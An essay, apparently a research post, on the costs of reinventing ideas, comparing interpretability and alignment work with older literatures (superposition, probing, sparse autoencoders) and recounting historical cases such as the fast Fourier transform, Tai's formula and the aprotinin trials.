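Several readers disagreed. One thought it normal for two groups to use different names, which can reflect real differences of interpretation. He said that almost any paper looks unoriginal if a critic searches the literature with hindsight, and he asked for an older paper that had made the same points with similar experiments. Another argued that people don't see everything that follows from what they know, so a new description can lead them to a conclusion they would otherwise have missed. This reader added that working something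 out again teaches a method as well as an answer. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but saw no sign that it had been in these cases.

A small example shows the limits of his equivalence. Suppose a layer with two neurons carries two features, *x* and *y*, and its activations are *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Both neurons are polysemantic and the representation is entangled, but nothing is in superposition, because there are as many neurons as features. *x* is half the sum of the activations, and *y* is half their difference. If the layer also has to carry a third feature, no formula can recover all three in every case, because two activations aren't enough to determine three feature values.

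Casper is therefore right that "entangled" is a fair translation of "polysemantic". But it doesn't mean the same as "superposition", which adds a claim about how many features there are. Casper's critic set too strict a standard, since a paper can repeat an old idea without repeating an old experiment.

### What the toy models added

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues write that superposition "isn't a novel idea". They connect it to neuroscientists' theories of coding and to compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements. They claim to have newly shown trained networks using superposition in a setting where the true features were known, and to have worked out when it happens.

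Their networks had to compress many features into a few neurons and then reconstruct them. In the smallest case, one neuron carries two features by storing *x* − *y*. The network reconstructs *x* from a positive activation and *y* from a negative one. If *x* is 0.8 and *y* is absent, the reconstruction is perfect. If *x* is 0.8 and *y* is 0.5, the activation is 0.3, so the network outputs 0.3 for *x* and 0 for *y*.

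Whether sharing the neuron reduces the error depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the total squared error averages about 0.0008. If the neuron stored *x* exactly and the network always guessed the average for *y*, the error would be about 0.016, nineteen times as large. If both features are always present, sharing the neuron is worse, with an error of 0.33 against 0.08. The two errors are equal when each feature is present about 57% of the time.

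Elhage and colleagues found sharp switches of this kind in their trained networks. When features were common, a network kept only the most important ones, as principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, would. As features became rarer, it represented more of them. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the case of two features and one neuron exactly and found another arrangement, in which both features push the neuron the same way. It appears when both are common and important.

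"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that a network can compute with features that share neurons. Computing the absolute value of one number takes two neurons, so without sharing, forty neurons could handle only twenty numbers. When most inputs were usually zero, a network with forty neurons handled more than forty numbers, with some error.

Researchers studying entanglement had mostly assumed that there were a few important factors, such as lighting and pose. Elhage and colleagues suggest that disentangling may be difficult partly because there are many rare features that matter only when taken together. The vocabulary of entanglement does not cover that suggestion, the switches or the calculation. But the evidence comes from very small networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results apply to real networks.

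The translation also brings useful old results with it. The theory of compressed sensing limits how many features a layer can hold. Under the assumptions of the toy model, if each feature is present with probability *p*, the limit is proportional to

*m* / (*p* log(1/*p*)),

where *m* is the number of neurons. Making features ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, therefore raises the limit less than sevenfold. From the work on disentangling comes a warning. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can disentangle factors without labels unless it makes assumptions about the data or the network. Sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, is one such assumption. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) joins compressed sensing to identifiability theory, which studies when data determine their hidden causes.

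### Contrast-consistent search and other equivalences

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that finds a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions without anyone telling it which answers are right. They wrote each question out twice, once answered "yes" and once "no", and recorded the activations. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimises

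(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, and the second is small when one of them is near zero. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, while one that answers 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25.

Burns and colleagues called this method contrast-consistent search. Casper preferred the name "contrastive probing" and thought "self-supervised" described the method better than "unsupervised", because it needs matched pairs of statements. He called these points nitpicks, but also noted that the paper didn't engage with earlier work on probing, in which others had already trained probes without labels.

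The older name would have pointed readers to the older worry that a probe can succeed by finding something other than what its designer intended. The formula has no term for truth, and in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can satisfy it as well as knowledge can. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each prompt, the probe often learned to detect which word had been added.

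Casper's other equivalences are looser. Some researchers explain a network by guessing the algorithm inside it and testing the guess. Casper compared the guessing to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification, which is notoriously hard to scale. A commenter found the comparison plausible but thought it "far too strong" to call this reinvention. The criticism is fair, because researchers who explain networks by hand don't claim to have invented automatic programming. The comparison is more useful as a forecast that explaining larger networks by hand will be much harder.

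He also warned about looking for a mechanism by deleting whatever a task doesn't need. Engineers do the same to compress networks. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed that deleting weights from an untrained, random network can leave one that performs a task well. So even if the part that remains can do the task, the full network may do it differently.

A commenter added that causal scrubbing, a method for testing such explanations, resembled earlier work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts on causal abstraction, which asks when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a complicated one. One of the developers of causal scrubbing replied that they knew that work well, thought their own was importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. The missing citation was therefore an oversight rather than a sign of reinvention or rebranding, although readers of the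 original post couldn't have known that.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how the field came to be divided in the way Casper described. In its strictest sense, mechanistic interpretability means discovering the causal steps by which a network gets from input to output. More loosely, it means any study of a network's internals. Some people use the term for whatever one community produces, and others use it for all interpretability research. The paper quotes Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, who thought the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability work seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network.

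Olah coined the term in 2020, when most interpretability researchers studied image classifiers. The dominant method was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. Confidence in these maps was falling after Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers hardly changed some of them. Olah wanted to distinguish his group's analysis of circuits, groups of connected neurons that do a task together, from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this was new and important in computer vision.

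In 2021 the group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Language researchers had been analysing the insides of networks since at least 2016. They had run a popular workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference had a track for it from 2020. The newcomers, many of whom came from outside the field and worried about catastrophic risk, mostly shared their results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers until mid-2023, so each side could easily overlook the other.

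Some duplication followed. Andreas said of one new paper that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Another example is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. A widely used guide traced it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Researchers also had the same arguments twice. Language researchers knew by 2018 that many probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving words random labels and checking whether a probe could learn those too. If a probe identifies parts of speech 97% of the time but reproduces random labels 93% of the time, much of its success may come from memorising words. Critics also objected that a probe shows only that information is present,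 not that the network uses it, and later made the same objection to newer methods.

Much of the evidence that the newcomers ignored earlier work consists of social media posts, and Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers into communities by their authors' backgrounds, which requires some judgement. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, the components a language model uses to look back at earlier text. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with explaining how two heads work together to continue a pattern, so that after "ABABA" the model predicts "B", and with making the whole field popular. By then some of the newcomers had taken up saliency methods again, so the distinction the name was meant to draw had largely disappeared.

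### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

If features share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. Elhage and colleagues recognised this as a standard problem, called sparse coding in neuroscience and dictionary learning in computer vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns that could be added together, a few at a time, to build any patch of a photograph. The patterns they found looked like short edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

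A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a network's activations. It turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *z*, from which it builds a reconstruction *x̂*, and training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀,

where ‖*z*‖₀ counts the entries of *z* that aren't zero. A large λ forces the autoencoder to describe each input with few entries. Olshausen and Field solved a separate optimisation problem for each image, whereas the autoencoder learns one quick calculation for all inputs. Researchers then usually ask a language model to label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

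Arora's group had already used sparse coding in 2016 to separate the different meanings of a word. In 2023 groups inside and outside Anthropic reported interpretable features from sparse autoencoders trained on language models, and much work followed.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these autoencoders with simpler methods. (This Arora is Aryaman, not Sanjeev.) The paper used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with texts written to include or leave out each concept. It tested how well each method detected the concept in a text, and how well it steered the model to bring the concept into its answers while still following instructions in fluent English. The simplest method that used the model's activations was difference in means. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with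 it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder with automatic labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
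| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The automatic labels caused most of the autoencoder's trouble in detection, since using labelled texts to choose the feature instead raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were often shallow. But even the higher score barely beats counting words, and choosing the feature this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the autoencoder, which fits the old objection that information in a representation doesn't necessarily drive the output.

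Other results that year were similar. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and mislabelled examples. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and reduced its work on autoencoders.

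*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) suggests that the earlier tests underrated autoencoder features. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Autoencoders then steered nearly as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting. However, the researchers discarded features that had little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches, so the test covered only the concepts that suited autoencoders best. Their method also needs labelled data, and doing without labels had been one of the autoencoder's main attractions.

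Attention to the probing literature would probably have produced these comparisons sooner for detection. One of the 2023 papers had compared autoencoders with other methods that need no labels, such as principal component analysis, but a supervised probe was the obvious method to compare against, and language researchers had been arguing about baselines for probes since 2018. Several of the researchers behind AxBench came from that tradition. The clearest case is the control that uses random weights. In January 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and automatic labelling rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Researchers had run the equivalent test on probes about seven years earlier.

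The probing literature would have been less help with the autoencoder's more distinctive purpose. A probe needs somebody to name the concept first, whereas Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a network, including those nobody had thought of, so that they could eventually argue that the network contains no mechanism for deceiving people. No baseline in AxBench tests that. Locatello's older result does bear on it, and the evidence so far is consistent with his warning. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features. If the list depends on the starting point, a feature's absence from it is weak evidence that the network lacks that feature.

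## Reinvention in other sciences and what it cost

Interpretability researchers learned twice, about seven years apart, that a method can seem to work on a network with random weights. Nobody has measured the harm from this delay, but researchers in some older sciences have measured some of the harm from reinvention. It ranges from a few indignant letters to hundreds of surgical patients receiving a placebo after earlier trials had shown that the drug being tested reduced bleeding.

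### Discovery in duplicate

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that people usually conclude from such cases that a discovery is almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist. He added that scholars, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, had been rediscovering this conclusion for centuries without developing it. Merton went further and hypothesized that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

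Lists of duplicates can't show how common duplication is, because they leave out discoveries made only once. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched for duplicates using the citations of more than 40 million journal articles. They counted two papers as a multiple discovery if each independently displaced the same older reference, which roughly means that later writers cited the new paper instead of the old one. Their results support Merton's main argument but not his statistical model, because a few discoveries had far more discoverers than it predicts. The method probably counts some loose matches, since two papers can replace the same reference without making the same discovery.

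Merton also argued that duplication is not necessarily wasteful. If each research team has a 30% chance of solving a problem within five years, three independent teams have a 66% chance that at least one succeeds, and ten have a 97% chance. An eleventh adds less than one percentage point. A funder who paid for only one team to avoid duplication would have a 70% chance of getting no solution in that time. Merton accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems that any competent person will solve, and he said nobody knew how to calculate the best number of teams for a hard one.

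Merton's argument fits people who work on an unsolved problem at the same time. It is weaker when the answer was published years earlier, though Merton argued that a published result may go unnoticed and a second discovery gives other scientists another chance to hear of it.

### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes a series of readings, such as a seismograph's record of an earthquake, and calculates how much of each frequency it contains. The obvious method takes about *N*² operations for *N* readings, or a million for a thousand readings. If *N* = *ab*, the calculation can be split into *a* shorter ones of *b* terms each and the results combined, which takes *N*(*a* + *b*) operations. With 1,000 = 10 × 100, that is 110,000. Splitting again, into 10 × 10 × 10, reduces it to 30,000. With continued splitting, the number of operations is proportional to *N* log *N*, which for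 a thousand readings is about a hundredth of what the obvious method takes.

Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a form of the fast Fourier transform in about 1805, while calculating the orbits of asteroids. It appeared in Latin in 1866, after his death. Others found versions of it later, including Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos, who published one in 1942 for work with X-rays. But the method became famous only after James Cooley of IBM and the statistician John Tukey published it in 1965.

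Cooley and Tukey's paper partly reinvented and partly borrowed earlier work. Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, recalls that the physicist Richard Garwin brought him Tukey's idea in 1963 and asked for a program. A patent lawyer at IBM's mathematics seminars wondered whether the company could patent it, so Cooley asked Tukey whether the idea was new. Tukey referred him to papers by Frank Yates, George Box and I. J. Good, whose work on rational choice also anticipated later alignment research. Good's version was very similar but required splitting the number of readings into factors with no common divisor greater than 1. For 1,000 readings, the factors are 8 and 125, and the calculation takes about 133,000 operations. Neither Cooley nor Tukey seems to have known about Gauss's method.

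Overlooking Gauss's algorithm did little harm before high-speed electronic computers, which had been in use for only about twelve years by 1965. Cooley points out that before then few people had enough data for the saving to matter much. The oversight did do some harm during those twelve years. In 1953 Cooley had programmed a method for Tukey that estimated the frequencies in a signal without a large Fourier transform, because large transforms took so much computation. After 1965, he and two IBM statisticians had to revise such methods. Garwin's main interest, which Cooley learned only later, was in detecting Soviet nuclear tests from a distance, since the Soviet Union would not agree to inspections. Having the algorithm earlier would have helped with the seismic records, but whether it would have changed the negotiations is speculation.

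### Tai's model

In 1994 the nutrition researcher Mary Tai published in *Diabetes Care* a method for estimating the area under a blood sugar curve. The method joins the readings with straight lines and adds the areas of the trapezoids beneath them. For example, hourly readings of 5, 9 and 6 give two trapezoids with areas (5 + 9)/2 = 7 and (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5, for a total of 14.5. Students learn this as the trapezoidal rule, and Babylonian astronomers used it before 50 BCE, but neither the reviewers nor the editors noticed that the method already existed.

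Several scholars wrote to the journal to object. Tai replied that she had derived the method herself in 1981, in a session with her statistical adviser. Her colleagues were already calling it "Tai's formula" and wanted something to cite. The paper had more than 500 citations by March 2025. The correction was cited much less. Cook (2010), in *you can be a hero with a simple idea*, repeats a reader's count of 137 citations for the paper and 3 for a letter titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule".

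Tai wasted little labour, since the rule takes minutes to derive, and the new name did not make its answers worse. But her readers missed what was already known about its errors. Straight lines cut below the top of a hump, so the rule tends to underestimate the area around a peak in blood sugar. Halving the interval between readings reduces the error to about a quarter. Tai instead checked her results by counting the squares under the curve on graph paper, and she treated that count as the true area. The letter pointed out that the count is itself an estimate.

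### Grit and conscientiousness

Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced "grit" in 2007, defining it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Psychologists had already studied conscientiousness extensively, a trait that covers being organised, reliable and hard-working. In 2017 Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms combined the results of 88 samples, with almost 67,000 people. They estimated the correlation between the two traits at 0.84 after allowing for measurement error, so about 70% of the variation in one goes with variation in the other. This is close to a textbook example of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of treating one trait as two because it has two names.

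Grit doesn't match conscientiousness exactly. Grit scales measure both perseverance and consistency of interests, and Credé and colleagues found that perseverance helped predict academic results even after they accounted for conscientiousness. Consistency of interests was a much weaker predictor. Studying perseverance alone might therefore have produced something useful sooner, without a new trait that combined it with a weaker predictor.

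Schools bore some of the consequences, because grit became popular with educators who hoped to teach it. Credé and colleagues doubted that such programmes would improve performance much, since grit was only modestly related to it. Educators could have learned the same caution from the longer history of research on conscientiousness before anybody designed a programme.

Unlike most new psychological terms, grit became popular enough for someone to check it. Ruben Arslan, Malte Elson and colleagues found that most measures in an American Psychological Association database had been used only once or twice. Walter Mischel joked that psychologists treat each other's theories like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use anyone else's. Studies that measure supposedly the same trait with different questionnaires are hard to combine, and studies that measure one trait under different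 names may never appear in the same search.

### Trials after the answer was clear

Medical researchers can measure neglect of earlier work more exactly, because each clinical trial is designed to answer a specific question and a reviewer can list every earlier trial that addressed it. In 2011 Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman did this for 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. The typical report cited only 21% of the earlier trials it could have cited. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 46% cited one or none. The typical report cited two earlier trials, however many there were.

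Researchers may have read more trials than they cited. But if a report leaves out earlier trials, a reader can't judge from it whether the new trial was worth running.

In 2005, Dean Fergusson and colleagues reviewed 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in heart surgery. The trials were published between 1987 and 2002 and compared the drug with a placebo or with no active treatment. The researchers combined the results in order of publication and found that by the twelfth trial, in June 1992, the estimated odds ratio for needing a transfusion had settled at 0.25. At that ratio, if 60% of patients would need a transfusion without the drug, about 27% would need one with it. The other 52 trials hardly changed the estimate. Their reports usually cited about a fifth of the earlier trials, and only 7 of the 44 reports published after the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients,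 cited it.

This differs from Gauss's case, because doctors who run another trial don't claim a new idea. But the cause is the same, and patients in the control groups had more transfusions than they needed. The more important questions were whether aprotinin was safe and whether it was better than cheaper drugs. Fergusson led a trial, published in 2008, that compared it directly with two of them in 2,331 high-risk patients. Within 30 days, 6.0% of the aprotinin group had died, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% of the groups given the other two drugs. Dozens of earlier trials had tested the same question about bleeding and were too small to show much about deaths.

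### Fairness and sequential decisions in computing

Psychologists in the United States began arguing in the 1960s about whether tests for jobs and colleges were fair to black applicants. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019), Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell compared this debate with the recent one about fair algorithms. They found that the psychologists had already proposed several definitions of fairness that machine-learning researchers later presented as new.

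Richard Darlington compared four such definitions in 1971 by writing each as a condition on correlations. Suppose the correlation between group membership and job performance is 0.3, and the correlation between test score and job performance is 0.6. Each definition then requires a different correlation between group membership and test score.

| Definition of a fair test | Required correlation between group and score |
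|---|---|
| People with equal scores go on to perform equally well, whatever their group | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 |
| The groups differ in scores as much as in performance | 0.3 |
| People who perform equally well have equal scores, whatever their group | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Scores are unrelated to group | 0 |

All four agree only if the groups perform equally well. The first three also agree if the test predicts performance perfectly.

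In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. ProPublica was relying on something like the third definition and the company on the first. Later that year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that versions of the two can't both hold unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. The same exceptions follow from Darlington's equations, published 45 years earlier. The newer theorem was still partly new, because it covers risk scores directly and doesn't rely on correlations.

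Researchers who knew the older debate could have said at once that the argument over COMPAS was about which definition of fairness to choose. They would also have known that, as Hutchinson and Mitchell report, the testing specialists had still not agreed on a definition by the late 1970s, and interest in finding one had faded.

In other parts of computing, older and newer research communities work at the same time. In 2019 Warren Powell, an operations researcher, counted more than a dozen communities that study sequential decisions under uncertainty, including the control engineers, economists and reinforcement-learning researchers discussed in earlier sections. These communities don't share a notation. In control theory *x* usually means the state of the system, while in mathematical optimisation it means the decision, so a reader who moves between the two fields can misread an equation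 even when every symbol is familiar.

Powell proposed a common model with five parts: the state, the decision, the new information that arrives, the rule for how the state changes, and the objective. He also sorted methods for making decisions into four classes. His scheme makes it easier to see when two algorithms are the same. As he recognised, each community's methods still suit the problems it started with. A technique for a warehouse with one product may be useless for an airline with thousands of flights.

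### Open problems with published answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't seen, and Weil deleted his post.

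A team at Google DeepMind was more careful. In January 2026 it reported using the company's Gemini models on 700 problems the site listed as open. It settled 13 of them. Five solutions seemed to be new, and eight were already in the literature. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

Finding the papers was useful because a keyword search returns only papers that use the searcher's vocabulary, and the solution to an Erdős problem may be a minor lemma in an article about something else. A language model can recognise the same statement in a different notation, which makes it well suited to finding reinventions. A person can then check each match by reading the paper.

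A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose half of the problems an AI system can solve already have a published solution, and a search finds 80% of those solutions. If the search finds nothing for a problem, the chance that a published solution exists is still 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%.

AI systems can also cause reinvention. The DeepMind team warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without citing its source. Someone who publishes the result may believe it is new. A mathematician who has forgotten reading a paper can make the same mistake, but a model is trained on far more papers than a mathematician reads, and asking it for its sources doesn't reliably reveal them.

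### Costs and benefits

Duplicated work is the most obvious harm from reinvention, and often the smallest. Cooley and Tukey sent the draft of their fast Fourier transform paper back and forth once and did the rest of their collaboration in a few phone calls. To find Gauss's earlier version, they would have had to search his collected works for a method they had no reason to think was there. Duplicated work becomes expensive when each repetition needs a laboratory or hundreds of patients.

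Missed results are often the greater loss. Someone who reinvents an idea misses what others have since learned about it, such as the error of the trapezoidal rule or the conflict between definitions of fairness. This loss grows the longer the older field has worked on the idea.

When a literature is split, every later reader has to find both halves. The split can persist even after it is discovered, as the citations of Tai's paper show, because people go on citing whichever name they learned first.

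The harm from a delayed answer depends on what people would have done with it. It was probably small for Gauss's method before computers, but it can be severe in medicine. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that if someone had systematically reviewed the existing evidence on babies' sleeping positions in 1970, parents could have learned much earlier not to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom alone.

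Independent confirmation helps only if the second route is separate from the first and some doubt remains. The thirteenth aprotinin trial removed very little doubt. Merton added that people have sometimes independently made the same mistake.

A second discoverer may also give an idea a better form. Cooley wrote his program so that each step overwrote the data from the previous one, which saved scarce memory, and others could run it without understanding the mathematics. The geophysicist Lee Alsop tried the algorithm on an earthquake record and found it faster than the usual method and also more accurate, because fewer operations meant fewer rounding errors.

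The last benefit is a new audience. IBM advertised the algorithm in *Scientific American*, and in 1967 about a hundred people, including heart surgeons, geologists and oceanographers, came to a workshop on it and worked on each other's problems. For example, Janine Connes had a set of 512,000 astronomical readings, which was too large for the fast memory of any existing computer, and a graduate student helped her write a program that could handle it.

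Independent confirmation is the only benefit of reinvention that requires the second discoverer not to know about the first. Anyone can improve an old idea or bring it to new readers while citing its source, as Cooley and Tukey did with Good's work.

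## What reinvention has cost alignment research

Nobody seems to have measured what reinvention has cost alignment research. Medical reviewers could count needless trials, but alignment researchers seldom agree on when a question is settled, so repeated work is harder to identify. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. It compares research on reward models with the older study of evaluation metrics, the programs that score machine translations and summaries, and tests whether researchers in each field had missed something known in the other. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of what researchers report about their own community, when ideas appeared, and who cites or works with whom.

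### What researchers report

Stephen Casper wrote in 2023 that he had often heard AI safety interpretability researchers advise junior researchers to start projects rather than focus much on reading the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces project experience but thought the advice led to blind spots. A survey of interpretability that he co-wrote had 21 subsections, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four.

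One reader of his post saw the same pattern in value learning and inverse reinforcement learning. Another thought that the Alignment Forum's knowledge of causality had largely stopped at an old textbook by Judea Pearl, and gave the example of finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's theory of causality, which doesn't start from a fixed list of variables. Academic researchers were already asking how to study causes without such a list. Asked where academics had anticipated Garrabrant's theory, the reader conceded that it was a different framework and claimed only that people rarely improve on a field they haven't read. The example therefore shows only that both groups were asking the same question.

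In another discussion, a commenter guessed that alignment researchers might have understood agency and predictive systems several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The commenter thought that people preferred reinvention because it was more fun and earned more karma, the points that readers award on these forums, whereas academic reviewers insist that authors build on earlier work. But the commenter attributed most of the problem to the nature of the subject. The guess depends on Friston's theory being the right one to build on, which many researchers would dispute.

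These reports come from people who chose to join discussions about insularity, and nobody has counted how often supervisors give the advice Casper heard. The advice may be sensible in some cases, because no field can read or cite everything. Suppose a literature search takes two weeks, finds a published answer half the time when there is one, and saves six months when it succeeds. The search is worthwhile only if the chance that an answer exists is above about 15%, because 15% × 1/2 × 26 weeks is roughly two weeks. For a question that only alignment researchers have had reason to ask, it may be better to start the project without searching. But this calculation counts only the searcher's own time, and finding a published answer can also save time for everyone who would have built on the rediscovery.

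### How long the connections took

The table gives dates for four ideas that alignment researchers share with older fields. The last column is the number of years between the newer statement of the idea and the earliest paper covered here that connects it to the older one.

| Idea | Older result | Newer statement | Bridging paper | Years to bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort shifts to what is measured | 1991 | 2016 | 2018 | 2 |
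| Inferring rewards from noisy choices | 1987 | 2008 | 2020 | 12 |
| Neurons that mix several features | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 | 5 |
| Scoring machine-written text | 2002 | 2018 | 2025 | 7 |

The gap between the older result and the newer statement isn't evidence of neglect, since hardly anyone worked on alignment in 1991. The gap before the bridging paper is more informative, but it only roughly indicates how long people were unaware of the overlap. Casper believed that Olah's group already knew about the research on entanglement in 2017, so during the five years in that row the group may have known about the work without discussing it. The group behind the 2008 method was not working on alignment, and somebody may have noticed the match with economics before 2020. In the last row, researchers had tried a learned metric as a reward model by 2021, so the fields were not completely separate for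 all seven years.

The table also leaves out alignment ideas that nobody has yet connected to their older counterparts, because there is no date to enter for them, and these may be the worst cases.

### Who cites and works with whom

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, used software to sort alignment writing into five clusters. Theoretical work appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mainly on arXiv. A few authors dominated the cluster on foundations. The analysis did not measure how often alignment researchers cite other fields.

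Gehrmann measured citations only between work on reward models and work on evaluation metrics. He sampled up to 300 papers a year from each field between 2021 and 2025 and checked whether the title or abstract of each work they cited contained a word typical of the other field, such as "metric" or "reward". Citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work on rewards or reinforcement learning. Word matching is crude, but the trends hardly changed from year to year.

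Other studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, which focuses on harms such as discrimination by automated systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined their ideas. By these scores, 60% of safety papers never mention ethics research and 75% of ethics papers never mention safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". That figure overstates the divide, because it includes papers that cite the other field in passing and technical papers with little reason to discuss it.

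They checked the scores by rating 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures are not an independent check. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that keeping the fields separate can encourage reinvention, but they don't count any cases of it.

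Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics group. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. If there are only two groups, these figures are consistent, because a collaboration between the groups counts in both groups' totals but only once in the overall total. Random pairing would put about half of collaborations within a group, so the two groups are more separate than chance would explain.

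But 51% of the authors in the network had papers matching both safety and ethics keywords, and the calculation seems either to leave these authors out or to assign them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the groups. The figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide.

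Both comparisons omit the fields that matter most here, such as economics, control theory and philosophy. Roytburg and Miller also exclude preprints and forum posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), the earlier review whose collection Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended, covers only peer-reviewed work. It acknowledges that this leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where missing citations are probably most common.

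### Did the older work hold the answer?

Overlooking earlier research does harm only if that research contained something useful. Gehrmann tested this on RewardBench-M, a benchmark that asks reward models to pick the better of two translations. Its builders found that models struggled with the harder pairs and concluded that the models needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but they hadn't tested any translation metric. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The table shows how often CometKiwi and the two best models in the original test picked the better translation in the hard pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

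| Direction of translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

Gehrmann's conclusion that the sophisticated mechanisms already existed is right for translation into Chinese and roughly right for German. But the old metric did much worse on translation into English, and its average over the four directions was lower than either model's. The benchmark's builders missed a strong baseline for part of their problem, although the older field had not solved all of it.

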